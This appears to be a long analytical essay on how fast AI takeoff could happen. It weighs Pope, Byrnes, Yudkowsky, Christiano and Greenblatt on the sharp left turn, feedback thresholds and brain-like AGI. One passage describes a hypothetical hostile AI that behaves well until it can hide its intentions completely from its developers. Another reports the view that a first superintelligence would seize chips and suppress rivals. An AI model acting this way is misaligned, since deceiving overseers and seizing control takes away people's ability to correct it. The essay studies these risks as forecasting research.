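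AI systems also lose more of what they learn than Pope allows. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that what a language model learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends unless something saves it, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. This loss is probably much smaller than in Pope's account of evolution, though, because pretraining has already stored an enormous amount of knowledge in the model.

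Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that Pope's two routes to fast takeoff look a lot like culture. He likens AIs that improve AI training to people working out how to teach others, and AIs that collect data for their successors to people writing textbooks. He also objects to Pope's billion-to-one condition, since the inner process only has to be better at the things that matter. He considers a move from helping with research to vast superintelligence within a few years sharp enough.

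Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if humans had improved slowly over millions of years and had consciously tried to spread their genes, people would surely have found this reassuring about AI, so the opposite history must be at least slightly worrying. He is right unless Pope's explanation is certain. Pope says that evolution is irrelevant if we understand what caused the human leap and if that cause is absent from AI, but the dispute about culture shows that the cause is far from certain. The human case is therefore still evidence for a sharp turn, but weak evidence, because several of the possible causes have no obvious counterpart in AI.

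### Byrnes's three conditions

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training. He thinks the genome is more like the code that programmers write, and training is more like the learning one brain does in a lifetime. So he replaces the evolution analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, and tests them in Africa, where they spread their genes well. Then she leaves, and when she returns today she finds ice cream, video games and birth control.

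In this story, Ev never upgrades the brain. Language models, by contrast, improve because people give them more layers, better data and new training methods. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with no such outside help. Byrnes attributes this to a loop with three parts:

- *Generation:* people come up with new ideas and pass them on.
- *Selection:* they keep the ideas that work or make sense and drop the others.
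- *Open-ended accumulation:* they build new ideas on the ones they kept, with no fixed limit.

He thinks Pope's account covers only the first. Language models, like humans, can take in and produce ideas quickly, but without selection and accumulation the result is more and more nonsense unless people sort through it.

Selection can rely on an external check, such as the rules of chess for AlphaZero, or on internal judgment. To illustrate internal judgment, Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics because they can often tell whether an idea is coherent, and their judgment also improves as they work. He considers this ability essential in fields such as military strategy or running a business, where no program can check the answers.

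How quickly such an AI could advance depends partly on how much it has to learn from experiments. Byrnes notes that some scientists make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements, so better judgment can partly replace data. But it can't remove all the waiting for results. Suppose a person takes a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance, and either experiment runs for three weeks. The AI gets only about twice as many successes per day, even though it designs experiments far faster.

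Byrnes defines the sharp left turn as the change from AI without open-ended autonomous learning to AI with it. Like Soares, he distinguishes this from AI doing AI research, which he compares to early humans breeding more intelligent children. Early humans transformed the world without doing so. Byrnes thinks each pass through the loop gives an AI new options that its programmers never tested, so the programmers may be as surprised as Ev was. He leans pessimistic about the AI's goals but is less sure than Soares that they will go wrong.

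Byrnes's version is less abrupt than the name "sharp left turn" suggests. He thinks a single training run with a better learning algorithm might produce the whole loop of autonomous learning, but he would bet on a more gradual transition of "maybe a couple of years". Even that may be too quick, because early versions of autonomous learning could be weak and inefficient, and developers might improve them step by step like any other technique. Byrnes gives good reasons to think that the complete loop would matter enormously, but they don't show that its parts will arrive close together.

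### How much of the loop exists in 2026

Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that no publicly available AI had the full loop to any significant degree, and that AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

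After this, nobody can reasonably doubt that AI meets the first condition. The proof also shows how far selection can go with an external checker. Lean can reject a false step, but it can't identify which of countless true statements are worth pursuing, so the work also required judgment, some of which came from Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work toward a setting that might let him combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end. AI therefore seems to partly meet the second condition, at least in mathematics. The proof is much weaker evidence about business or military strategy, where a mistaken idea can survive for years.

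Accumulation is harder to assess. Anyone can now use the theorem in further proofs, whether or not they understand why it is true. But Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Machines may still build on results that people can't follow, but people will find it hard to use any new ideas in them. Human experts have unpacked an earlier AI proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which quotes a mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

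AI agents also accumulate information by writing notes for later use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this could become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any breakthrough, as models get better at using their notes. Some models still use notes poorly. Kimi K2.5, for example, tended to treat an irrelevant note at the start of its text as important, whereas Claude ignored it.

Notes leave the model's weights, or parameters, unchanged. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that this matters for safety because people can delete a harmful document from an AI's memory but have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

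Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that the distinction determines whether the AI is really learning. He argues that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert. He proposes training a language model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to consult. He predicts that the model couldn't build on them. It would need to understand several concepts before it could understand another, and because its weights are fixed, all of them would be new to it again each time it produced a word.

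A commenter on that post replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write better ones. The commenter also thought that AI research might need few really new concepts, so a model could automate it without passing Byrnes's test. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it in March 2026. Until somebody does, his claim that notes can't be enough is only a plausible prediction about language models.

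Some researchers are already trying to change the weights after training. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. In February, Sakana AI presented a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to a language model's weights. Byrnes called such ideas "cool" but said they weren't the kind of learning he meant.

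An experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in November comes closer. They gave a language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the model found an internal pattern that separated the answers it had finished from those that ran out of space, then weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and more edits raised it further. In another test, the researchers damaged models and had them repair themselves. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) notes that larger models did this better.

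This is accumulation in the weights, which Byrnes had found missing in 2025. But the grades came from outside, and the edit sounds more like correcting a bad habit than learning new mathematics. To meet Byrnes's third condition, a model would have to keep improving in this way for a long time, including in subjects where nobody can grade it.

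## Why progress before a threshold might say little about what follows

Byrnes can accept that language models have improved steadily and still expect a sharp left turn, because he thinks something those models lack would cause it. More generally, if one process drives AI progress up to some level of ability and a different process drives it from there on, smooth progress below that level doesn't show that progress will stay smooth above it. The earlier record would look the same whether the second process was slow or explosive.

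This argument only defends the fast-takeoff view against the evidence of gradual progress. It gives no reason to believe that such a threshold exists or that progress beyond it would be fast. It also depends on the premises that a different process will take over at some point and that this hasn't already happened.

### The pile in Chicago

Yudkowsky's usual illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago stadium in 1942. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi calculated that the multiplication factor, the number of new fissions each fission causes, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

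*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the rest of the story. With a neutron multiplication factor below 1, the pile was only a warm heap of bricks. On December 2, with the factor at 1.0006, its radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, to about 16,000 times the starting level. Someone who knew only how warm the smaller piles had been would have had no reason to expect that growth.

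When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speeds, Christiano claimed that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied that such claims were often true, but not in the way people pictured. There had been an almost critical nuclear pile before the critical one, but it came "one hour earlier". The Wright brothers had built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He said people might likewise look back on GPT-3 as a precursor, but it wasn't transforming society because it was below the threshold for doing so.

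Even in these examples, some people had grounds to expect the abrupt change. Fermi knew roughly at which layer the pile would go critical, and the Wrights, as Yudkowsky himself mentions, had built a wind tunnel.

The pile's reaction also grew slowly by nuclear standards after it crossed the threshold. It doubled only every two minutes because it still depended on a small share of neutrons that come out after a delay. If the factor had gone about 0.65% higher, the reaction would no longer have needed the delayed neutrons and, according to the supplement, the pile would have exploded. Fermi knew about this second threshold and stopped well short of it.

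### A threshold in the strength of feedback

The same arithmetic applies to AI that helps to improve AI. Suppose each improvement leads to *r* further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

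Suppose people make one improvement a year on their own, *r* starts at zero and rises by 0.1 a year, and the follow-on improvements arrive almost immediately.

| Year | *r* | Improvements per year | 1 ÷ improvements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | no limit | 0 |

Over the first five years the pace of progress doubles, growing about 15% a year. Extending that trend would give about 3.5 improvements in year nine, when the true number is 10. But the last column falls in a straight line, so someone who plotted it could see within a few years that it would reach zero in year ten.

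But an observer can infer *r* from the last column only by knowing how much people contributed by themselves. A doubled pace of progress could mean that *r* has risen to 0.5, or that *r* is still zero and people have doubled their own efforts. AI companies have increased their spending enormously, so an observer who watches only what the best models can do may not be able to tell which has happened.

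Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) described a way to separate the two. A reader had argued that computer chips were already improving themselves, since engineers used computers to design them. Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's next chips would be delayed if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much faster they would work with computers from 2018. A larger difference would mean stronger feedback. He didn't work at Intel and couldn't answer either question. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as an open problem. By late 2026 evaluators were trying to estimate how much AI contributes to AI research, so *r* is no longer completely hidden.

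*r* could still change suddenly. A reader commenting on *Recursion Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, pointed out that neutrons in a pile have no choice about what they do. If all office workers had to spend their time making better computer tools, the reader thought, tools that made them 10% more productive would be enough for a runaway. In a real economy, most people use better tools for other work. AI companies likewise use much of their computing power to serve customers. A company that moved that power to research could raise *r* within weeks, without its models becoming more capable.

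Measurements made below the threshold can also mislead if *r* behaves differently above it. The supplement gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test with three times the expected yield. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel was inert, even though nuclear physicists had a far better theory of bombs than anybody has of AI.

### How long each round takes

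Each round of feedback takes time, although the table assumes that follow-on improvements arrive almost immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper, calls this time the generation time and argues that earlier models of self-improving AI neglected it. A round might take months or years if AI has to design better chips, but much less time if it only has to rewrite the software around an existing model.

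A threshold is harder to notice when each round of improvement takes a long time. If *r* is 0.9 and each round takes six months, one improvement eventually leads to a total of 10. Only about four of those arrive within two years, and reaching nine takes more than ten years, so an observer could easily conclude that feedback was weak.

But long rounds also slow progress after the threshold. With *r* at 1.1 and six-month rounds, the pace of progress takes about three and a half years to double. A threshold hidden by long rounds therefore doesn't lead to an overnight takeoff unless the rounds become much shorter. There is presumably a limit to how short they can get. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth can't become infinite in a finite time if the rounds never fall below some minimum length, but growth can still be faster than exponential, which is reason enough for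 concern.

Christiano made the related point in 2021 that if some AI could take off in a day, then one that could take off in a month would have existed years earlier and taken off first. In the example, this means *r* would pass 1 while the rounds were still fairly long.

Yudkowsky thought AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would arrive about a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that is great at it. He based this on humans, who went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost nothing in evolutionary time. This inference is the weakest step in his argument, because the length of an evolutionary era doesn't determine how long an AI company needs for a round of research. Christiano's version is more plausible for feedback strength, since companies would be working on both *r* and the length of a round before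 the threshold. It is less convincing if one discovery could change both at once.

### A missing ability

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said the first world-ending AI might be the first to pass a multiplication factor of 1, to keep improving as it got more computing power, or to acquire "the real core of generality". Only the multiplication factor measures feedback strength. In 2022, Soares guessed that he or Yudkowsky had sometimes conflated the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds.

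The difference matters because people can measure weak feedback, but an ability that AI lacks altogether may leave nothing to measure. Suppose that how much an AI can discover on its own is the product of three abilities, such as Byrnes's generation, selection and accumulation, each scored from 0 to 1. If two of them rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 while the third stays at 0, the product stays at 0. If the third then rises to 0.5, the product jumps to about 0.4. The product would have reached only 0.125 if the third had risen to 0.5 while the others were still at 0.5.

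Smooth progress in other abilities can hide the threshold and make the eventual jump larger. Yudkowsky made a similar argument, pointing out that our ancestors couldn't write computer programs when they first began to think deeply. The first AI with general intelligence, by contrast, might start with superhuman skill in every field that has a large dataset, and its developers could then give it a hundred times more computing power.

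Christiano's essay answered this by arguing that if general intelligence is so useful, designers will sacrifice speed and money to get it early, so the first AI that has it will be weak. Yudkowsky thought this was "very plausibly true" but saw no reason why it should then take years to get from the weak version to a dangerous one. The toy model can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't specify whether a missing ability arrives gradually. If the third score goes from 0 to 0.05 and then to 0.1, the product rises gradually too.

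People can also supply the ability an AI lacks, as Ngo argued about AI's impact in general. For example, a human researcher can pick out an AI's good ideas when it can't do so itself. The combined results then improve more smoothly, but it is harder to tell from them what the AI could do alone.

In Yudkowsky's most worrying example, an AI's behavior could change suddenly without a jump in its abilities. He imagines an AI that wants to act against its developers but can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean. It does nothing because it would be caught. Once it is certain it can conceal everything, it no longer has that reason to wait. Its ability to conceal things might improve smoothly from one level to the other, perhaps in two hours, while its developers see only good behavior until the end. A longer record of good behavior is therefore hardly reassuring, because a hostile AI that expects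 to be caught also behaves well. But the example assumes an AI that already has hostile goals and understands its situation, so it isn't evidence that such an AI is likely.

### The exchange under Byrnes's essay

In 2025 a commenter on Byrnes's essay about the sharp left turn argued that AI abilities would probably grow fairly smoothly and predictably. The commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of the accuracy one wants. On that estimate, a 10% gain in accuracy takes nearly seven times as much computing power, and doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much. The commenter concluded that better hardware alone would improve AI only slowly, but added that large algorithmic discoveries could speed up progress and that recursive self-improvement could "blow up this argument".

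Byrnes replied by paraphrasing the argument, uncharitably by his own admission, as the claim that there would never be a sharp left turn because there had been none so far. His essay's main claim was that the turn hadn't happened yet. He said people could argue about what such a change would do to an AI's goals, but couldn't settle the question by observing models from before the turn.

The commenter answered that the point had been about how fast a turn would happen, not whether it would. To the commenter, "sharp left turn" suggested something getting out of control overnight, which the cost of computing power made unlikely. Byrnes replied that the change he had in mind didn't depend on computing power, just as human progress since the Stone Age hadn't depended on bigger brains. The commenter thought they mostly agreed, since Byrnes expected the transition to take perhaps a couple of years.

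The commenter is right that an improvement which depends on computing power will be gradual if computing power is that expensive, and that a turn without warning would be surprising if progress is continuous. But the 20th-power estimate describes one way of training one kind of model. Byrnes is right that no amount of data about present training methods can show how much computing power a better learning algorithm would need.

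His reply is less convincing if it means that today's models are no evidence at all about the turn, because that would follow only if autonomous learning developed separately from them. The models that edited their own weights in November 2026 suggest that parts of autonomous learning could develop inside language models, where researchers can observe how much each part adds. Observations from before the turn also can't show that it will be sharp if they can't show that it will be gradual.

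### When earlier progress is informative

Past progress is a good guide when the same process continues and the forecast covers a short range compared with the record behind it. The researcher Carl Shulman reasoned this way in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a follow-up to the 2021 debate. The scaling laws for language models, which relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power, had held while these inputs grew by eight or nine factors of ten. Shulman was therefore pretty confident that they would hold for the next two factors of ten, but not for the next ten.

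People may also be tracking the wrong quantity. Yudkowsky warned that a graph can stop measuring what people think it measures even before its trend breaks. He said that home computers became much faster in the 1990s but hardly any faster in the 2010s, while people redrew the graphs of Moore's Law so that the trend seemed to continue.

Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a clear break from the earlier trend in Go programs, produced by a fairly small technical innovation. Shulman bet on AlphaGo before the match, partly because he had looked at that trend and at how much more DeepMind was spending than its predecessors. AlphaGo's strength was much less surprising to someone who tracked spending as well as the strength of Go programs than to people who tracked only their strength.

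A threshold that lies ahead may still have visible effects before it is reached. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that Yudkowsky and Christiano could find a bet that would resolve before the end, because they agreed about nearly everything until the "zero-to-one transition" that Yudkowsky expected. Shulman nevertheless suggested that huge kinks in the graphs of AI's error on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, would be a sign that Yudkowsky was right. The kinks would have to come from a single discovery with far more impact than the transformer, not from more computing power. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's. He didn't predict them for the following three years, but thought they would become more likely as the end approached. So the longer AI keeps getting stronger without such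 kinks, the more that should count against his view, though never decisively.

A smooth record also rules out thresholds at the levels AI has already passed. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that AI without the core of general intelligence would get stuck below the level of a village idiot. Language models have since well surpassed that level in many fields. Anyone who still expects a threshold has to place it higher or argue that the models have already crossed it. How much this should lower their confidence depends on where they expected the threshold to be.

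Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised the possibility that AI had already passed the threshold. She understood Yudkowsky to think that some early innovation had let the brains of primates or birds scale up better than those of dinosaurs. In the follow-up discussion, she asked why the counterpart in AI couldn't be the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust their parameters. Both inventions are decades old, so if she is right, language models have been past the threshold all along, and their progress is direct evidence about what follows it.

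## Language models as a detour from the AI that matters

Cotra's suggestion makes sense only if language models belong to the same line of development as superintelligence, and Byrnes (2025) thinks they don't. *Foom & Doom 1* defends something close to Yudkowsky's old picture, in which a small team with little hardware gets from an unimpressive system to superintelligence very quickly. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, and that many of them consider the old picture refuted. He replies that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI. On this view, language models are a detour, and their smooth progress has little bearing on how abruptly superintelligence will arrive.

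### Imitation and its ceiling

Byrnes attributes almost all of a language model's power to imitation learning. Imitation gives a model useful abilities quickly, because people have already done the work of finding things out. But existing human knowledge is also a natural ceiling, and he sees no clear way for a model to get far above it.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from what he calls brain-like AGI, which would learn roughly as the human brain does. It would learn from people, but not by copying what they say. A person who hears something they don't understand says "huh?" and doesn't start repeating it in similar situations. Children can even create a grammatical language without having one to copy, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would ever produce grammatical sentences.

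A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go and chess. Getting a program like AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little. Byrnes expects the same of brain-like AI, since a system that learns without copying humans isn't limited to human level.

Language models also make the early stages of a new kind of AI easier to overlook. It will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something that language models can't, and by then it must already be able to use language and do useful intellectual work. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't have stopped the AI before this point, so he expects nearly all of the difficulty to come while few people are paying attention.

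Byrnes's main evidence that such an AI is possible is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with that one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their makers compensate for its absence with computing power and engineering.

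Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has to run a restaurant. People who expect language models to become superintelligent tend to imagine collecting emails from successful restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant to train in, though no human owner ever needed either. In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that needing such training matters little for takeoff speed if the training is quick and cheap. Byrnes agreed, but thought that it often wouldn't be, and that sometimes the data wouldn't exist.

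### Byrnes's numbers

Byrnes presents his estimates as guesses:

- *Research:* 0–30 person-years to get from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AIs take over AI research and covering the same distance takes millions of person-years.
- *Time:* 0–2 years. At the low end, a single training run covers the whole distance, perhaps within a week.
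- *Hardware:* about one consumer graphics card, enough both to run a human-level AI at human speed and to train it from scratch.
- *Arrival:* "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025.

The hardware guess is the most surprising, and *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend it in detail. Byrnes also describes it as a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². The H100, a common data-center chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them would need 23 days at full speed. This roughly matches the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects training to take on about that many chips. One commenter put a human lifetime of thinking at about 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times as many. Running them would have cost around $200,000 in 2025, which a small company could afford.

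A brain-like AI would also need experience. If a person takes 20 years to grow up, an AI that did the same in two weeks would have to learn about 500 times as fast. Byrnes expects this speedup to come from faster hardware, many copies learning in parallel, and the removal of human inefficiencies. It is easier to believe for reading or programming than for anything that involves waiting for the outside world.

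The resulting superintelligence would not know everything. Byrnes imagines one that has never come across cryptocurrency. It might be unable to answer a question about the subject at first, but after a day of reading and trying out the code, it would understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert.

### An abrupt takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes explains his disagreement with other people who expect a fast takeoff by using a formula from Bostrom:

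rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, improving AI is hard and gets harder, but AIs do so much of the research that progress speeds up anyway. Byrnes thinks the right kind of AI will be easy to improve. Even without help from AI, 15 people could do thirty person-years of work in two years, and 100 people could do it in less than four months if they could divide it up perfectly.

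Byrnes agrees that self-improvement could happen too, but thinks it would only shorten the end of an already short period. He disagrees with Yudkowsky, who put much more weight on AI's skill at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI with this skill would have got it from a general competence that also applies everywhere else, so the critical part of the takeoff would already be over.

Byrnes expects takeoff to be localized as well as fast. A team that needs so few chips doesn't have to sell anything to pay for them, so the growing revenue that Christiano predicts might not appear. The developers would also rather improve their system than release it. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, with better chatbots that everyone takes for granted.

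Low training costs could also erode the leader's advantage. Byrnes estimates that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups could use it. Hanson found this sort of leak reassuring in 2008, but Byrnes doesn't, because he expects the first superintelligence to use even a short lead to seize chips and hold back its rivals. He also doubts that a few intermediate stages would help, because even if mediocre human-level AIs spread around the world for five years, the first system far above them could still overpower them all.

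### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt's main objection is that an inferior version of brain-like AI would come first. It might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match top experts, while already being better than them at some tasks. Companies with large data centers could run it anyway. So he expects someone to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, using a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

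He doesn't think a simple core means quick development either. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that getting from there to today's models still took many years of research.

Greenblatt also questioned the lesson from Go, since programs took years to cross the human range in that game. But in a single training run, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rose from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40. From this he estimated that ten times as much computing power raises a program by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players differ. Going from a skilled human (2 standard deviations above the median) to strongly superhuman play (7.5 above) would then take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations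 per tenfold increase around the level of top humans, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

These figures weaken the case for a fast takeoff less if Byrnes is right about hardware. If a human-level AI fits on one graphics card, a company with hundreds of thousands of better chips can supply even the larger factor immediately. Data centers built for language models could reveal brain-like AI early by running inefficient versions of it, if those versions work at all. Otherwise, the data centers could make the jump larger when an efficient version appears.

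Greenblatt also thought that developers would get useful results sooner by combining a brain-like AI with imitation learning or a language model. Byrnes compared imitation learning to a reflex to repeat whatever other people say, which would hinder a person's learning. He added that a combination no better than a language model wouldn't affect his estimate, which starts only when the new AI can do things that language models can't.

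Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful alone. If there are 20, the first few might produce a weak AGI and the rest might take much longer. One reader who had modeled the brain's basal ganglia expected AGI to look like a language model with extra parts attached. In that case, language models wouldn't be a detour. Byrnes thinks the cortex is what matters and that AI researchers already know about the other parts. But he also says there are dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, which makes it hard to be confident about what is missing or how many discoveries it will take.

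Another problem is that his starting point moves as language models improve. A new kind of AI has to do more before it counts as relevant, so the remaining distance to superintelligence gets shorter even if the new AI develops no faster than before. The jump from the best available AI also gets smaller, because that AI is already better. Byrnes's 0–2 years could therefore be right without much of a discontinuity.

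In another comment, Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that a new method or a sudden algorithmic advance would produce a jump equal to at least two years of overall AI progress before AIs could fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that this would happen before vastly superhuman AI. He gave only about 3% to something like the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He also said that his expectation of a slower takeoff didn't depend much on language models reaching AGI. Someone could therefore accept that language models are a detour and still reject Byrnes's takeoff, since a new kind of AI could also develop gradually.

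### How much language models owe to better algorithms

During the exchange, Byrnes asked Greenblatt what algorithmic progress in language models had consisted of. He gave his own answer in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months, and Amodei had guessed at a fourfold improvement every year. Byrnes argues that these figures mix several things together. He thinks that, excluding the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

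Byrnes relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an experimental study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested key innovations from that period in small models and could account for a factor of less than ten. They estimated that other innovations added another factor of less than ten. Byrnes argues that much of the gap arises because the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with size. If developers switch to transformers once and then build larger and larger ones, their algorithms can appear to keep improving.

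Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the reduction could come from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from adapting the software to the hardware, and 8× from better data.

Byrnes cares about this because it bears on how quickly the next kind of AI would mature. If researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they adopt a method, brain-like AI would mature quickly once somebody had the basic idea. If each method needs thousands of person-years of refinement, it would mature slowly, as Greenblatt expects. Byrnes thinks language models are weak evidence for the first view.

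A reader of the first version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain too, because it lets a small model do what once took a larger one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes such later training and finds that the computing power needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025.

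What Byrnes counts matters more here than the exact figures. He leaves out data because he thinks brain-like AI won't depend on it. But in his breakdown of nanochat, everything other than cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 100 over seven years, and the core algorithm contributes only a factor of 5 to that. A method that needed similar work on data and software would take years to mature. The history of language models therefore supports a sudden takeoff mainly for people who already accept that brain-like AI would need little data and few chips.

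### Who finds the next paradigm, and when

Researchers call a basic approach to building AI a paradigm. Some people who doubt that language models can reach AGI conclude that AGI must be far away, because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, answers them with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *T* years have passed without a new paradigm, the chance of waiting at least another *t* years is

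*T* / (*T* + *t*).

The transformer is nine years old, so this gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. It also gives about a 25% chance, within five years, of an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

Byrnes would mostly accept those dates, but Alexander also expects the new paradigm to start at the level where language models stop improving and to progress at the same rate. In his account, new paradigms have mostly let AI keep improving with scale after an older method stopped producing gains, and large companies won't risk one while the current method still works. This describes large companies reasonably well, but it is less convincing for a small group that finds a method needing a thousandth of the computing power, because the data centers that exist by then could give that method an enormous head start.

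Language models might also find the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes said in 2025 that he didn't expect this, because he thought language models would remain research tools comparable to Google or PyTorch, a popular programming library for AI. He also wasn't sure he cared whether it happened, because his concern was the more dangerous world that would come afterward.

The second answer leaves out that many AI researchers working in parallel could speed up takeoff. If 10,000 of them could divide 30 person-years of work perfectly, they would finish in about a day. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, but takeoff could still be even faster than Byrnes expects. It would also start in a world that already had thousands of capable AI researchers, and probably at a large company rather than in an obscure group's basement.

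### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Byrnes also had to explain why nobody had found the simple core of intelligence despite decades of work and billions of dollars. He pointed out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others found an elegant mathematical treatment. He also argued that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be simple even though a million-dollar prize had not produced one, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

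The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found is enormous and unreadable. Somebody may still find a short one, but for now the hypothesis is a poor example of a simple idea that everyone missed. The suitcase and Pearl's work remain good examples, so Byrnes's general point holds.

Byrnes's comparison of language models to Google is less convincing, because a search engine couldn't have made the key suggestion that Alpöge credits to Claude. Byrnes had chosen this problem to illustrate how hard the missing idea about intelligence might be to find, so an AI's help in solving it makes it more likely that AI will help find that idea too.

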